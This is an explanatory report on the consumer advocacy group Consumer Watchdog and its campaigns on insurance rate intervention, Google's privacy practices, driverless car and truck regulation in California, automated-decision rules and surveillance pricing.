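# Consumer Watchdog on driverless cars, California AI bills and OpenAI's restructuring

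## Consumer Watchdog's origins, methods, money and early campaigns against Google

Consumer Watchdog is a consumer advocacy nonprofit in southern California. Harvey Rosenfield, a lawyer who had lobbied for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, founded it in 1985 as the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights. Its offices were long in Santa Monica, but its latest tax return lists an address in Los Angeles. The group became known for its work on insurance, which is still most of what it does. It has also campaigned on health care, oil prices and money in politics, and since 2008 on the technology industry, which led it to driverless cars and AI. Nader's organisation, Public Citizen, where Rosenfield once worked, is separate.

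Rosenfield is now the group's counsel. Jamie Court canvassed door to door for Proposition 103 after college, joined the staff in 1994 and has been president since 2003. He is known for stunts, and once dumped a truckload of pinto beans at a health insurers' conference to mock the "bean counters" he accused of overruling doctors. Carmen Balber is executive director. Two former newspaper reporters have done most of the technology work. John M. Simpson spent about thirty years with the Gannett newspaper company, rose to deputy editor of USA Today, and in 2005 answered the group's advertisement for a "hell raiser". Justin Kloczko covers technology and privacy for the group today.

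### How the group applies pressure

Proposition 103 began as a bill to regulate insurance rates, which Rosenfield drafted and industry lobbyists killed in Sacramento. In 1987 he turned it into a ballot measure. His campaign spent $2.9 million against the insurers' $63 million and tried to deliver truckloads of cow manure to Farmers Insurance. Voters approved the measure in November 1988. It made the state insurance commissioner an elected official and required insurers to get the commissioner's approval before changing rates. It also let members of the public contest rates as intervenors, outside parties to the regulator's proceeding who can collect fees for their work.

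The group still uses the same kinds of pressure and usually starts with the cheapest, which is to publish an investigative report or a press release and try to get it into the news. In 2024 it issued 90 releases and, by its own count, generated about 2,000 news stories. If an agency is writing a rule, the group files comments to put its objections on the record. In November 2025, for example, Consumer Watchdog (2025) sent Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara more than fifty pages urging him to withdraw new rules on intervenors.

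Intervening in rate cases costs more. When an insurer applies for a new rate, the group petitions to join the case, and its lawyers and hired actuaries challenge the insurer's calculations. The Department of Insurance, which the commissioner heads, is also a party. The three either settle or argue the matter at a hearing. In a case settled in 2026, State Farm had asked for 30% more from homeowners and 52% more from renters. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Lara's New Rules Threaten Voter-Enacted Rights to Challenge Insurance Rates*, the increases were 17% for homeowners and under 1% for renters, and policyholders of all kinds paid about $492 million less than State Farm had requested. The 17% matched an emergency increase already in force, so the settlement spared homeowners a further rise but did not lower their bills.

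Consumer Watchdog sues when an agency will not act. Its *Verified Petition for Writ of Administrative and Traditional Mandate* (2025) asked a court to overturn Lara's refusal to pay the group and an allied foundation for their part in two rule-making proceedings.

It also works through the legislature. In Sacramento, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it and lobbying for it, while a legislator carries it as author. In autumn 2026, the governor vetoed two bills that had grown out of wildfire survivors' campaigning and passed both houses. In *How Gavin Newsom's Petty Politics Burned Wildfire Survivors*, Balber (2026) attributes the vetoes to the governor's personal politics.

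The group backs up its other methods with the threat of another ballot measure, as it did over financial privacy. Legislators were stalling a bill that would have required banks to get customers' consent before sharing their data. The group published part of the Social Security numbers of legislators who opposed the bill, to show how cheaply such data could be bought, and allies began gathering signatures to take the question to voters. Governor Gray Davis signed a privacy law in 2003. The group also has a sister organisation for ballot work, Consumer Watchdog Campaign, which can lobby more freely than a charity can. It reported in its 2022 tax return that it had promoted the Fairness for Injured Patients Act, a ballot measure on medical malpractice. The measure's backers withdrew it before a vote, once legislators agreed to raise the state's cap on malpractice damages.

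### The quarrel over intervenor fees

An intervenor can request reasonable legal and expert fees only after a case ends, and it must show that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, as the Consumer Federation of America (2024) explained in a letter defending the group. In rate cases, the insurer pays the fees and passes the cost on through premiums.

Insurers say this gives the group a reason to contest every rate filing. Their charge is stronger because Rosenfield helped write the rule under which he is paid. The Los Angeles Times' *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions* (2024), a profile of Rosenfield, found that Consumer Watchdog was the intervenor in 75% of the rate filings that had one. It also reported that the group had received $11.6 million in fees over two decades. Lara's spokesman accused the group of "defending its own insurance piggy bank". The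 concentration has since grown. In 2025 the group received $1.47 million of the $1.51 million in fees awarded to all intervenors, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Total Compensation Awarded to Intervenor* (2026).

Lara (2026) made the official case in *Response to letter opposing transparency and accountability reforms*, addressed to more than thirty organisations that opposed his new rules. He cited his department's August 2024 ruling on the group's eligibility for fees, which found, among other things, that the group duplicated the department's own analysis, was not transparent about whom it represented, and relied on the fees as a primary source of funding. He also quoted Rosenfield as saying "I make a lot of money", a remark reported by Capitol Weekly.

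In its defence, the group told Insurance Journal (2026) that the 2025 sum covered work going back to 2021, including 14 rate challenges for which the commissioner had delayed payment, and that slow payment is a main reason so few other organisations take part. It says it challenged only about 160 rate applications in 21 years, while the department approved more than 4,000 filings in 2024 alone. It also points out that premiums cover the cost of insurers' own lawyers and actuaries. Some of its support comes from former insurance officials. John Garamendi, twice insurance commissioner, told the Los Angeles Times, "Yes, they're a big pain, but that's their job." The CFC Education Foundation (2026) submitted testimony from Adam Cole, formerly the department's general counsel, that intervenors had "nearly universally" helped the department reach better decisions.

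The argument is mostly about how much money the interventions save. The group claims they saved more than $6 billion from 2002 through 2024, with less than 25 cents in fees per $100 saved. It calculates the savings by subtracting the approved increase from the requested one, which credits it with any cuts the department's staff would have made anyway. The department calls the result highly inflated, and it is right about the method. The group also found that on home insurance, insurers got 38% less than they requested when it intervened and 2–3% less when it didn't. That comparison is better but still favors the group, which presumably picks the filings with the most inflated requests.

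But policyholders come out ahead on the $11.6 million in fees if the group's work caused about 0.2% of the $5.51 billion reduction it then claimed, and it very likely did. The more serious complaint is delay, because insurers who wait a year or more for a decision may stop writing policies. Patrick Sullivan, an editor at the trade publication Risk Information, told the newspaper that intervenors did not cause the long waits.

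Lara's rules, which took effect in August 2026, set stricter tests for fees and require intervenors to disclose funding sources and potential conflicts of interest, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara's landmark transparency and accountability reforms now in effect* (2026). The group says the rules let a commissioner refuse, after the work is done, to pay anyone who has opposed his policies. The rules may not last, because Jane Kim, who claimed victory in the November 2026 election for commissioner, is to review Lara's reforms, according to Jergler's *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (2026).

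### Income, spending and board

The latest available tax return covers 2024. Siviq's *Consumer Watchdog*, a profile compiled from the group's returns, gives these figures:

| 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $5.89 million |
| of which attorney fees | $4.03 million |
| of which contributions and grants | $1.70 million |
| Total spending | $5.74 million |
| of which litigation programme | $3.63 million |
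| of which energy | $0.74 million |
| of which health care and insurance reform | $0.61 million |
| of which privacy, corporate accountability and political reform | $0.45 million |

Attorney fees were thus about two-thirds of income, which seems to support Lara, but the intervenor fees he controls were a modest part of them. His department's table shows $643,530 in intervenor fees for the group in 2024, or 11% of revenue. The return reports attorney fees as a single line, but most of the rest probably came from court cases, since the group also sues companies, including car insurers and the pharmacy chain CVS. The mix of income also varies widely from year to year. In 2023, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Watchdog*, contributions brought in $2.5 million and fees under $1 million.

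Proposition 103 fees also have little to do with technology, since they are for insurance matters and can't be earned by commenting on driverless-car rules. The group's technology work falls under the smallest of its four programmes, which also covers two other subjects and accounts for about 8% of spending.

The board's five voting members are Court, Ellen Snortland (treasurer and secretary), Scott Olsen, RoseAnn DeMoro and Tammy Smick. The return lists four of them as independent. Court received $418,791 in pay and benefits, and Balber received $237,305. The group also paid Rosenfield $450,000 for legal services, which it had to report as a transaction with an interested party.

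Insurers have called the group a "dark money front". The public version of its tax return does withhold donors' names, but foundations report their own grants. Grantable's *Consumer Watchdog*, which collects those reports, lists $3.6 million from 14 funders between 2020 and 2024, led by the Sustainable Markets Foundation with $1.5 million. Much of the money was for climate and energy work, and none of the thirty most recent grants is labelled as technology or privacy. The second-largest funder, which gave $950,000 for work on the shift away from fossil fuels, is the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whom the group had portrayed as the villain of a cartoon a decade earlier.

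### Inside Google

Simpson started the Google project in 2008. Its website, Inside Google, was meant to teach the public about online privacy and hold Google accountable for tracking people without their explicit permission. The Rose Foundation, a California charity, funded the work with a $100,000 grant.

In early 2009, while Congress was debating an economic stimulus bill, Consumer Watchdog publicly called on Google to stop "a rumored lobbying effort" to allow the sale of electronic medical records. Google called the claim "100% false and unfounded", as MediaPost's *Google Tries To Kibosh Funding Of Critic* reported, and said it supported strong privacy protection for such records. On 9 February Bob Boorstin, Google's director of corporate and policy communications, emailed the Rose Foundation, which funded the group. The Benton Institute's *Google Tries To Kibosh Funding Of Critic* quotes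 him asking the foundation to consider whether there were "better groups in which to place your trust and resources".

Tim Little, who ran the foundation, refused and passed the emails to the group, according to Consumer Watchdog. The group published the text, Court complained to Schmidt, and Boorstin put out an apology. Court replied that neither he nor the foundation had received one directly. Google had a fair grievance, since by the group's own wording the accusation rested on a rumour. But by taking that grievance to the group's funder, Google gave the group a stronger story about the company than its weak one about medical records.

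Some observers wondered whether the project was working for Google's rivals. An article that Consumer Watchdog reposted on its site said the group was so aggressive that "one might suspect they're funded by Microsoft or AT&T". The writer rejected the idea because the money came from the Rose Foundation, which drew on class-action settlements earmarked for privacy advocacy. That explains the known grant, but outsiders cannot check the group's other funding because there is no public list of its donors. The article offered no evidence that either company had paid the group.

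In May 2010 Google admitted that the cars photographing streets for its Street View maps had also recorded data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. Simpson called it one of the biggest wiretapping scandals in American history. To show members of Congress that it could affect them, the group checked for open networks at the home of Representative Jane Harman and announced that Google could have picked up her traffic. The check showed that her network was exposed, but not whether Google had recorded anything from it. That summer the group also ran its cartoon in Times Square, which depicted Schmidt as an ice-cream man collecting data on children.

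Federal regulators gave the group part of what it wanted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, closed its Street View inquiry in 2010 without a penalty, though Google later paid $7 million to settle with a large group of states. In 2011 Google agreed to overhaul its privacy practices in an FTC settlement over a different product. The settlement covered many of the issues Consumer Watchdog had raised, but it followed a complaint from another organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Consumer Watchdog filed again in 2015, asking the FTC to make Google extend to Americans the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed.

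### Who decides what in California

The federal government was the main regulator of Google's search and mapping business. But Google needed California's permission for its self-driving cars, and Consumer Watchdog had to deal with several authorities there at once.

The legislature passes bills and the governor signs or vetoes them. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether driverless taxis may carry paying passengers, so a robotaxi company needs approval from both. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes and enforces rules under the state's consumer privacy law. The attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor, enforces consumer law and supervises charities, including whether they use their assets only for their stated purposes. The insurance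 commissioner, whose elected post was created by Rosenfield's ballot measure, oversees insurers' use of algorithms to set rates.

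## The campaign over driverless cars, robotaxis and trucks

Consumer Watchdog took up driverless cars in 2012, extending its privacy dispute with Google. State Senator Alex Padilla had introduced SB 1298, a bill to allow the cars on California's roads, and Google was the main force behind it. The group wanted an amendment that, as Simpson described it in *Google cars data collection warrant scrutiny*, would limit the cars to collecting only the data they needed to operate. Padilla and Google would not accept it. In *Don't Allow Google's Driverless Cars on Our Highways Without Strong Privacy Protection* (2012), the group told an Assembly committee that merely listing the data the cars collected would not protect anyone.

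Consumer Watchdog then asked Governor Jerry Brown to veto the bill, but he signed it at Google's headquarters. The law required the DMV to write the detailed rules, so the group took its privacy demand to the agency. It argued that companies should need a customer's opt-in consent before using the data for anything else, such as advertising, according to MotorwayAmerica's *New driverless car regulations must protect privacy*.

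The group also wanted a human driver able to take over, and public reports of anything that went wrong. The DMV's first testing rules, in force from September 2014, largely met both demands. They required a driver behind the wheel of every test car. Companies had to report crashes within ten business days and file a yearly report on disengagements, when a human took over because the automated system had failed or safety required it.

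But the DMV kept the crash reports secret. In March 2015 the group requested Google's correspondence with the agency and learned that one of the cars had crashed. Consumer Watchdog (2015) wrote to Google's leaders asking them to publish the report. The Associated Press then revealed crashes involving cars operated by Google and the parts maker Delphi, and Google acknowledged eleven since it began testing. Simpson raised the matter at Google's shareholder meeting in June, and two days later the company began publishing monthly summaries. On 18 June the DMV released six reports with personal details removed, as the group recounted in *California DMV Changes Policy; Now Will Release Robot Car Accident Reports*.

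The group shares the credit with the Associated Press, which had made its own records request and, when the DMV refused, argued that the agency was misapplying the confidentiality law, according to CBS News. The group has a better claim to credit for the DMV's decision to begin posting the reports online in October 2015, which it had recently suggested, according to its *California DMV Will Post Autonomous Vehicle Accident Reports On Its Website* (2015). Consumer Watchdog also petitioned for a neutral party to investigate each crash, but companies still file their own accounts.

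### What disengagement reports measured

Google's first disengagement report covered its California testing from autumn 2014 through November 2015. Its cars drove 424,331 miles in that time, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*. The group's *Google's Own Robot Car "Disengagement" Report Shows Need For Driver Behind Wheel* (2016) gives the two types of disengagement, from which the averages follow:

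| Type of disengagement | Number | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|
| The technology failed and handed over control | 272 | 1,560 |
| The test driver chose to intervene | 69 | 6,150 |
| Total | 341 | 1,244 |

Simpson asked how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel, brakes or driver after results like these. The question was fair in 2016, since a car that gave up control 272 times still needed a driver. But the count doesn't show how many of these events were dangerous. Google replayed the incidents in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

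Comparing companies was even harder. In the same period, Mercedes-Benz reported 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles, or one every 1.4 miles, while Tesla reported none and gave no mileage. Mercedes' rate was about 900 times Google's, but that probably overstated the difference between their cars. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) explained that companies tested on different roads, recorded different things, and trained their drivers to take over whenever they felt uneasy.

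Companies could also leave incidents out of their reports. Reporters riding in cars from Cruise, General Motors' driverless unit, saw one stop behind a taco truck and another behind a bus, and each stayed there until the safety driver steered around the obstacle. Neither incident appeared in Cruise's report, according to Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018). Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt complained that the measure encouraged companies to test in easy places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Waymo, which was Google's car project until 2016, said the figures gave no relevant insight into its technology, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. Both companies had an interest in discrediting the measure, but they were right about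 its faults.

Consumer Watchdog used disengagement figures more carefully in some years than in others. It reasonably compared one company's results over time when it noted that Waymo had improved only slightly, from one disengagement every 5,127 miles in 2016 to one every 5,596 in 2017. A later release, *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven*, pooled 145,402 disengagements from 28 companies into an average that didn't describe any one company's cars. Waymo's own figure in that round of reports was about 11,000 miles per disengagement.

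The reports also had a gap that suited the industry and made them least useful for the cars that most needed monitoring, those with no human inside. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), companies did not count disengagements in these cars, so a remote operator could take over without the takeover appearing in the figures.

California's DMV stopped requiring the reports under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must instead report total mileage, system failures, hard braking during tests, and "immobilizations", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue without human help. Many of the 272 failures in Google's first report would probably still count,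 but most of the 69 interventions that drivers chose to make would not.

### The 2018 rules, Congress and the Tempe crash

While the companies tested, the DMV was writing a second set of rules for cars the public would use. Its first draft, in December 2015, required a licensed driver who could take control. Simpson said the agency had got it "exactly right". Google was "gravely disappointed", and Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, warned that the draft might push the industry to other states.

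Later drafts of the DMV's rules no longer required a driver. They relied on a federal checklist of 15 safety points, which Balber described as "written on toilet paper" because it set no standard that a car had to meet. Consumer Watchdog wanted the DMV to keep driverless cars off the roads until federal regulators had enforceable standards, but it supported the draft limits on data use and in-car advertising, as well as a standard form for disengagement reports.

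The final rules took effect on 2 April 2018, according to Crowell & Moring's *Humanless Self-Driving Cars to be Tested for the First Time* (2018). They let companies test and deploy cars with nobody at the wheel, provided that test cars had a communication link to a remote operator. Simpson compared this to a video game, "except lives will be at stake". Companies had to either tell people what extra data they collected or make it anonymous, but they did not need opt-in consent. The rules kept the crash and disengagement reports that the group wanted for test cars, but the duty to file them ended once a company had a deployment permit. The group also objected to this gap in *New CA Rules Make Dangerous Video Game Out of Robot Car Testing*, and spent the next several years trying to close it.

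In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred California and other states from regulating how driverless cars were designed or performed and let manufacturers sell many more cars exempt from federal safety standards. A companion Senate bill, AV START, cleared committee. Consumer Watchdog opposed both bills because they would have displaced state rules before any federal ones existed. AV START never reached a floor vote, and both bills expired at the end of 2018. Representative Bob Latta, who sponsored the House bill, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in 2026.

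On 18 March 2018, two weeks before California's rules took effect, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Simpson called for a national moratorium on public testing until outside experts had analysed the crash. Uber suspended its tests and Arizona barred it from resuming them, but other companies kept testing and California did not delay its rules.

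The crash only partly supported the group's case. Federal investigators found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, so the technology was not ready, as the group had said. But the car also had a human at the wheel, which was the safeguard the group had been asking for, and investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. A person who watches a machine for hours may not be ready to intervene.

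### Tesla's advertising

Tesla sold driver-assistance software that needs constant human supervision under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. In May 2018, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety, a Washington nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate whether Tesla's advertising misled buyers into thinking the cars could drive themselves. The FTC never brought a case.

In July 2022 the California DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend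 the company. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

The outcome was close to what the two groups wanted, though it came from a different agency nearly eight years after their complaint. It is unclear whether the complaint influenced the DMV.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

By 2023 Cruise and Waymo were running driverless cars in San Francisco and wanted the CPUC's permission to charge fares throughout the city at all hours. Much of the opposition came from the city, whose transportation authority said some cars had blocked traffic for periods ranging from minutes to hours. Officials learned of these stops mostly from 911 calls. The CPUC approved both companies' requests in August by a vote of three to one.

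Within days Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could formally sanction Cruise only by suspending or revoking a permit, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, after it learned that the company had not shown it the full video. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

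Consumer Watchdog became involved afterwards, when it supported AB 3061 in the legislature. The bill, by Assemblymember Matt Haney, would have required companies to report crashes, traffic violations and disengagements to the DMV during both testing and commercial service, and required the DMV to publish the reports. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 3061* (2024), the group said that the DMV "neither collects nor reports data" once a company moves to full deployment. This was right about the legal duty but overstated the practice, since companies had continued to send the DMV crash reports and federal rules also required crash reports. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, also registered support for the bill. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "unworkable and duplicative".

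The bill passed the Senate 31 to 7 and the Assembly 65 to 4, according to LegiScan's *CA AB3061*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2024, along with several other technology bills.

The DMV's 2026 rules then included much of what the bill had proposed. Companies must report crashes under every type of permit, and keep doing so even if the federal government drops its own requirement. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet, area or hours without suspending it altogether. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty.

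When San Francisco's traffic lights failed in a power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds.

The legislature has since returned to Simpson's 2018 concern about remote staff. The DMV's rules accept foreign driving licences, so a company could direct its cars from overseas. SB 1246 requires remote drivers to be based in the United States, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) lists the bill as signed into law in September 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) does not list Consumer Watchdog among the bill's supporters.

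### How safe the robotaxis are

For years the group maintained that cars were not safe enough to use without a human inside who could take control. Crash data now suggest otherwise, at least for Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

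Waymo researchers wrote the study, which is a reason for some caution. The comparison also depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported to police, and the 85% figure is imprecise because serious crashes were rare. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily.

The study covered too few miles to show whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive some 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The study covered less than a fifth of that distance.

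Waymo's record does not transfer to its competitors either. Companies nationwide reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths to federal regulators between 2021 and mid-2026, but crash counts mean little without the miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, could analyse Waymo in 2026 because the company volunteers its mileage. Other companies do not, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

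The group therefore looks right about disclosure but wrong about Waymo's cars as they drive now, though not necessarily as they drove in 2016. California's new mileage requirement should eventually allow the same test of other companies operating there.

### The fight over driverless trucks

Trucks came later because the DMV's 2018 rules excluded vehicles above 10,000 pounds. While those rules were still in draft, Consumer Watchdog urged the agency to start writing rules for testing robot trucks. The legislature acted first, passing AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry that would have required a human in the cab. The vote was 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2023, saying the DMV already had the authority it needed.

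Aguiar-Curry tried again the next year with AB 2286. The bill would have required a trained "human safety operator" in every heavy automated vehicle and a DMV report on safety and jobs by 2030. The DMV could not have permitted driverless deployment until a year after a legislative hearing on that report, and then only with the express approval of the legislature and governor.

Supporters of the bill argued that driverless cars had already caused enough trouble in San Francisco, and that a heavy truck could do far more damage. Opponents said it would cut short the DMV's work on truck rules and hold back a technology that might save lives. The trade press, including Lockridge (2024), described the bill as an effective ban. It would still have allowed trucks to drive themselves with a person aboard, but much of the commercial appeal of a driverless truck lies in not paying a driver, so the companies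 had reason to see it as a ban.

This was mainly the unions' campaign. The Teamsters backed the bill, but neither Assembly committee analysis from April 2024 lists Consumer Watchdog as a supporter. Consumer Watchdog took a public position after Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, Kloczko complained that the governor had relied on weaker draft rules from the DMV, and that existing rules did not require a safety driver in deployed heavy trucks. The second complaint was misleading, because those rules did not allow automated heavy trucks on public roads.

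California's April 2026 rules now let companies test and deploy heavy autonomous trucks, eventually with nobody on board. Before deploying, a company must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver, at least 100,000 of them in California, and then another 500,000 without one. It must also submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules still exclude hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads and household movers, and they keep trucks off most streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

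A million miles of testing is too few to show much about deaths. A truck fleet fifty times as deadly as average American traffic would still have a better-than-even chance of completing the tests without killing anyone. The tests can reveal frequent failures and minor crashes, but the DMV will have to rely on the companies' safety arguments and on what happens after deployment to judge the rarest and worst ones.

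The Teamsters, not Consumer Watchdog, challenged the rules in court. In a suit announced in August 2026, the union's California arm alleged that the DMV had avoided a full economic study by using a process meant for changes with costs or benefits below $50 million. According to the Teamsters (2026), the agency had claimed that autonomous trucks would not eliminate a single job. The DMV declined to comment. By then, Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak had permits to test trucks in California with safety drivers (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

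Another Aguiar-Curry bill, AB 33, would bar driverless vehicles from delivering goods directly to homes and businesses, but it was on the Senate's inactive file in July 2026. Congress may first decide whether states can require a human in the cab. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, wants federal law to override such requirements, and the House transportation committee has advanced a highway bill that includes parts of his plan.

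## Automated decisions, surveillance pricing and insurers' algorithms

Consumer Watchdog first objected to Google's cars because the company could use the data they collected for other purposes. Since 2023 the group has made a similar complaint about automated decision systems, software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. Kloczko has done most of this work, which has involved the CPPA, the legislature and a return to insurance issues.

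### The CPPA's rules on automated decisions

In 2020 California voters passed Proposition 24, which created the CPPA and directed it to write rules that would let people opt out of automated decisions and learn the logic behind them. The agency was just beginning that work in March 2023, when Consumer Watchdog published *Unseen Hand* (2023), a report on profiling by algorithms.

The report compiled findings by journalists, courts and other advocates. One of its best examples came from Germany, where a public employer's software ranked job applicants using data that included gender and severe disability. Applicants could get an interview only through the ranking, and a court found that no human had meaningfully intervened. Other passages were much weaker. The report blamed college enrolment algorithms for students who drop out in debt, but the survey it cited measured only how much dropouts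 owed.

In a letter sent with the report, Consumer Watchdog (2023) asked for a right to opt out of any decision "based on fully or partially automated processing" that had legal or other significant effects. Spam filters, satellite navigation and other low-risk tools would be exempt. Before the decision, companies would have to explain in plain terms which personal data they used and how much each factor counted. The group said this would bring California closer to European privacy law, but the proposed opt-out went further than the European right, which covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

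The agency's first draft, in November 2023, was close to what the group wanted. It gave people notice, an opt-out and access to information about how a system had been used on them, according to *California Issues Discussion Draft of Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023), and a companion draft dealt with risk assessments. But some board members wanted looser rules by the time formal rulemaking began a year later, as the group noted in Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*. The board cut the rules heavily in 2025 and adopted them by five votes to none on 24 July. These were the main changes, drawn largely from Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*:

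| | Earlier drafts | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces a human decision or "substantially facilitates" it | Replaces a human decision, or substantially replaces it |
| Decisions covered | Lending, jobs, housing, education, health care, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods | Lending, jobs, housing, education, health care |
| Workers profiled by AI | Could opt out | No separate right |

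The change from "facilitates" to "replaces" matters most. Suppose an employer's software scores every job applicant, and a recruiter reads each application and its score but usually follows the score. Under the earlier wording, the score was a key factor in the decision, so the employer would have had to tell applicants about the software and explain, on request, how it had affected them. Under the final wording, the employer doesn't have to do either, as long as the recruiter is really making the decision. Applicants are still protected if the software rejects them without a person reviewing their application.

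Consumer Watchdog doubted that recruiters would really make the decisions themselves. In the group's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, Kloczko predicted that companies would point to a person "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day". The final rules partly address this. A human reviewer counts only if he or she understands the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result, so a signature alone should not be enough. But the employer judges whether its own reviewers meet this standard, and an applicant who never hears about the software cannot dispute that judgment.

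Business groups, legislators and Governor Newsom had told the agency its drafts would be expensive, might stifle innovation and would usurp the legislature's role, according to CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway to track* (2025). Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had co-sponsored Proposition 24, also thought the drafts went beyond what the law allowed. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, considered even the final version too broad. Its regional director said in the IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* that a privacy agency should not be "broadly attempting to regulate the use of automated technology and AI".

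The objection about authority is hard to reconcile with Proposition 24, which told the agency to regulate automated decisions, though it left room to argue about how far. The objection about cost was stronger. Agency staff estimated that the cuts would reduce businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. But much of that saving comes from covering fewer people, so it doesn't show that the narrower rules are better value. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, called the result strong, reasonable and clear. The Electronic Privacy Information Center agreed with Consumer Watchdog that lobbying had weakened the rules.

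Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, and the first risk assessments are due by 31 December 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year*. Regulators can ask to see those assessments, but companies don't have to publish them.

The legislature has since restored some protection for people who already have a job. SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from disciplining or firing someone solely on the output of an automated system. If the system was the main evaluator, a human must review and corroborate its finding, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The state's labour federation sponsored the bill. A broader bill, AB 1018, would have given people notice and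 a way to appeal in insurance and criminal justice as well, two areas the CPPA had dropped. Its author postponed it in September 2025 to negotiate with the governor and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters reported.

### The evidence on surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing means charging people different prices for the same product based on data about them. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which prices change with supply and demand. *Surveillance Price Gouging* (Kloczko, December 2024) collects known and suspected cases, mostly from the press.

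The Target case was among the best documented. The retailer's app offered a television for $499.99, then raised the price to $599.99 once the shopper entered the store's car park. California prosecutors won a $5 million settlement over Target's failure to disclose the lower price, not over the difference itself. Kloczko also wrote that the travel site Orbitz charged Mac users more for hotels, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Surveillance pricing* (2026), Orbitz steered them towards more expensive hotels. That may be objectionable, but it is different from charging them more for the same room.

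The group also ran a small test. Two people requested the same ride from the same company at the same time, and one was quoted $5 more on Lyft and $1 more on Uber. The report printed Lyft quotes from phones with more and less battery power, which hinted at a cause, but Kloczko rightly conceded that the reason was unclear. One pair of rides per company can't distinguish the use of personal data from a promotion, a random price experiment or a momentary change in demand. Telling these apart would take many pairs that differed in only one respect, such as battery level. A year later, he compared two more Uber fares, near Chicago, and found a gap of just over a dollar. Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Alert Details Uber Example of Surveillance Pricing* (2025) acknowledged that Uber has repeatedly denied the practice.

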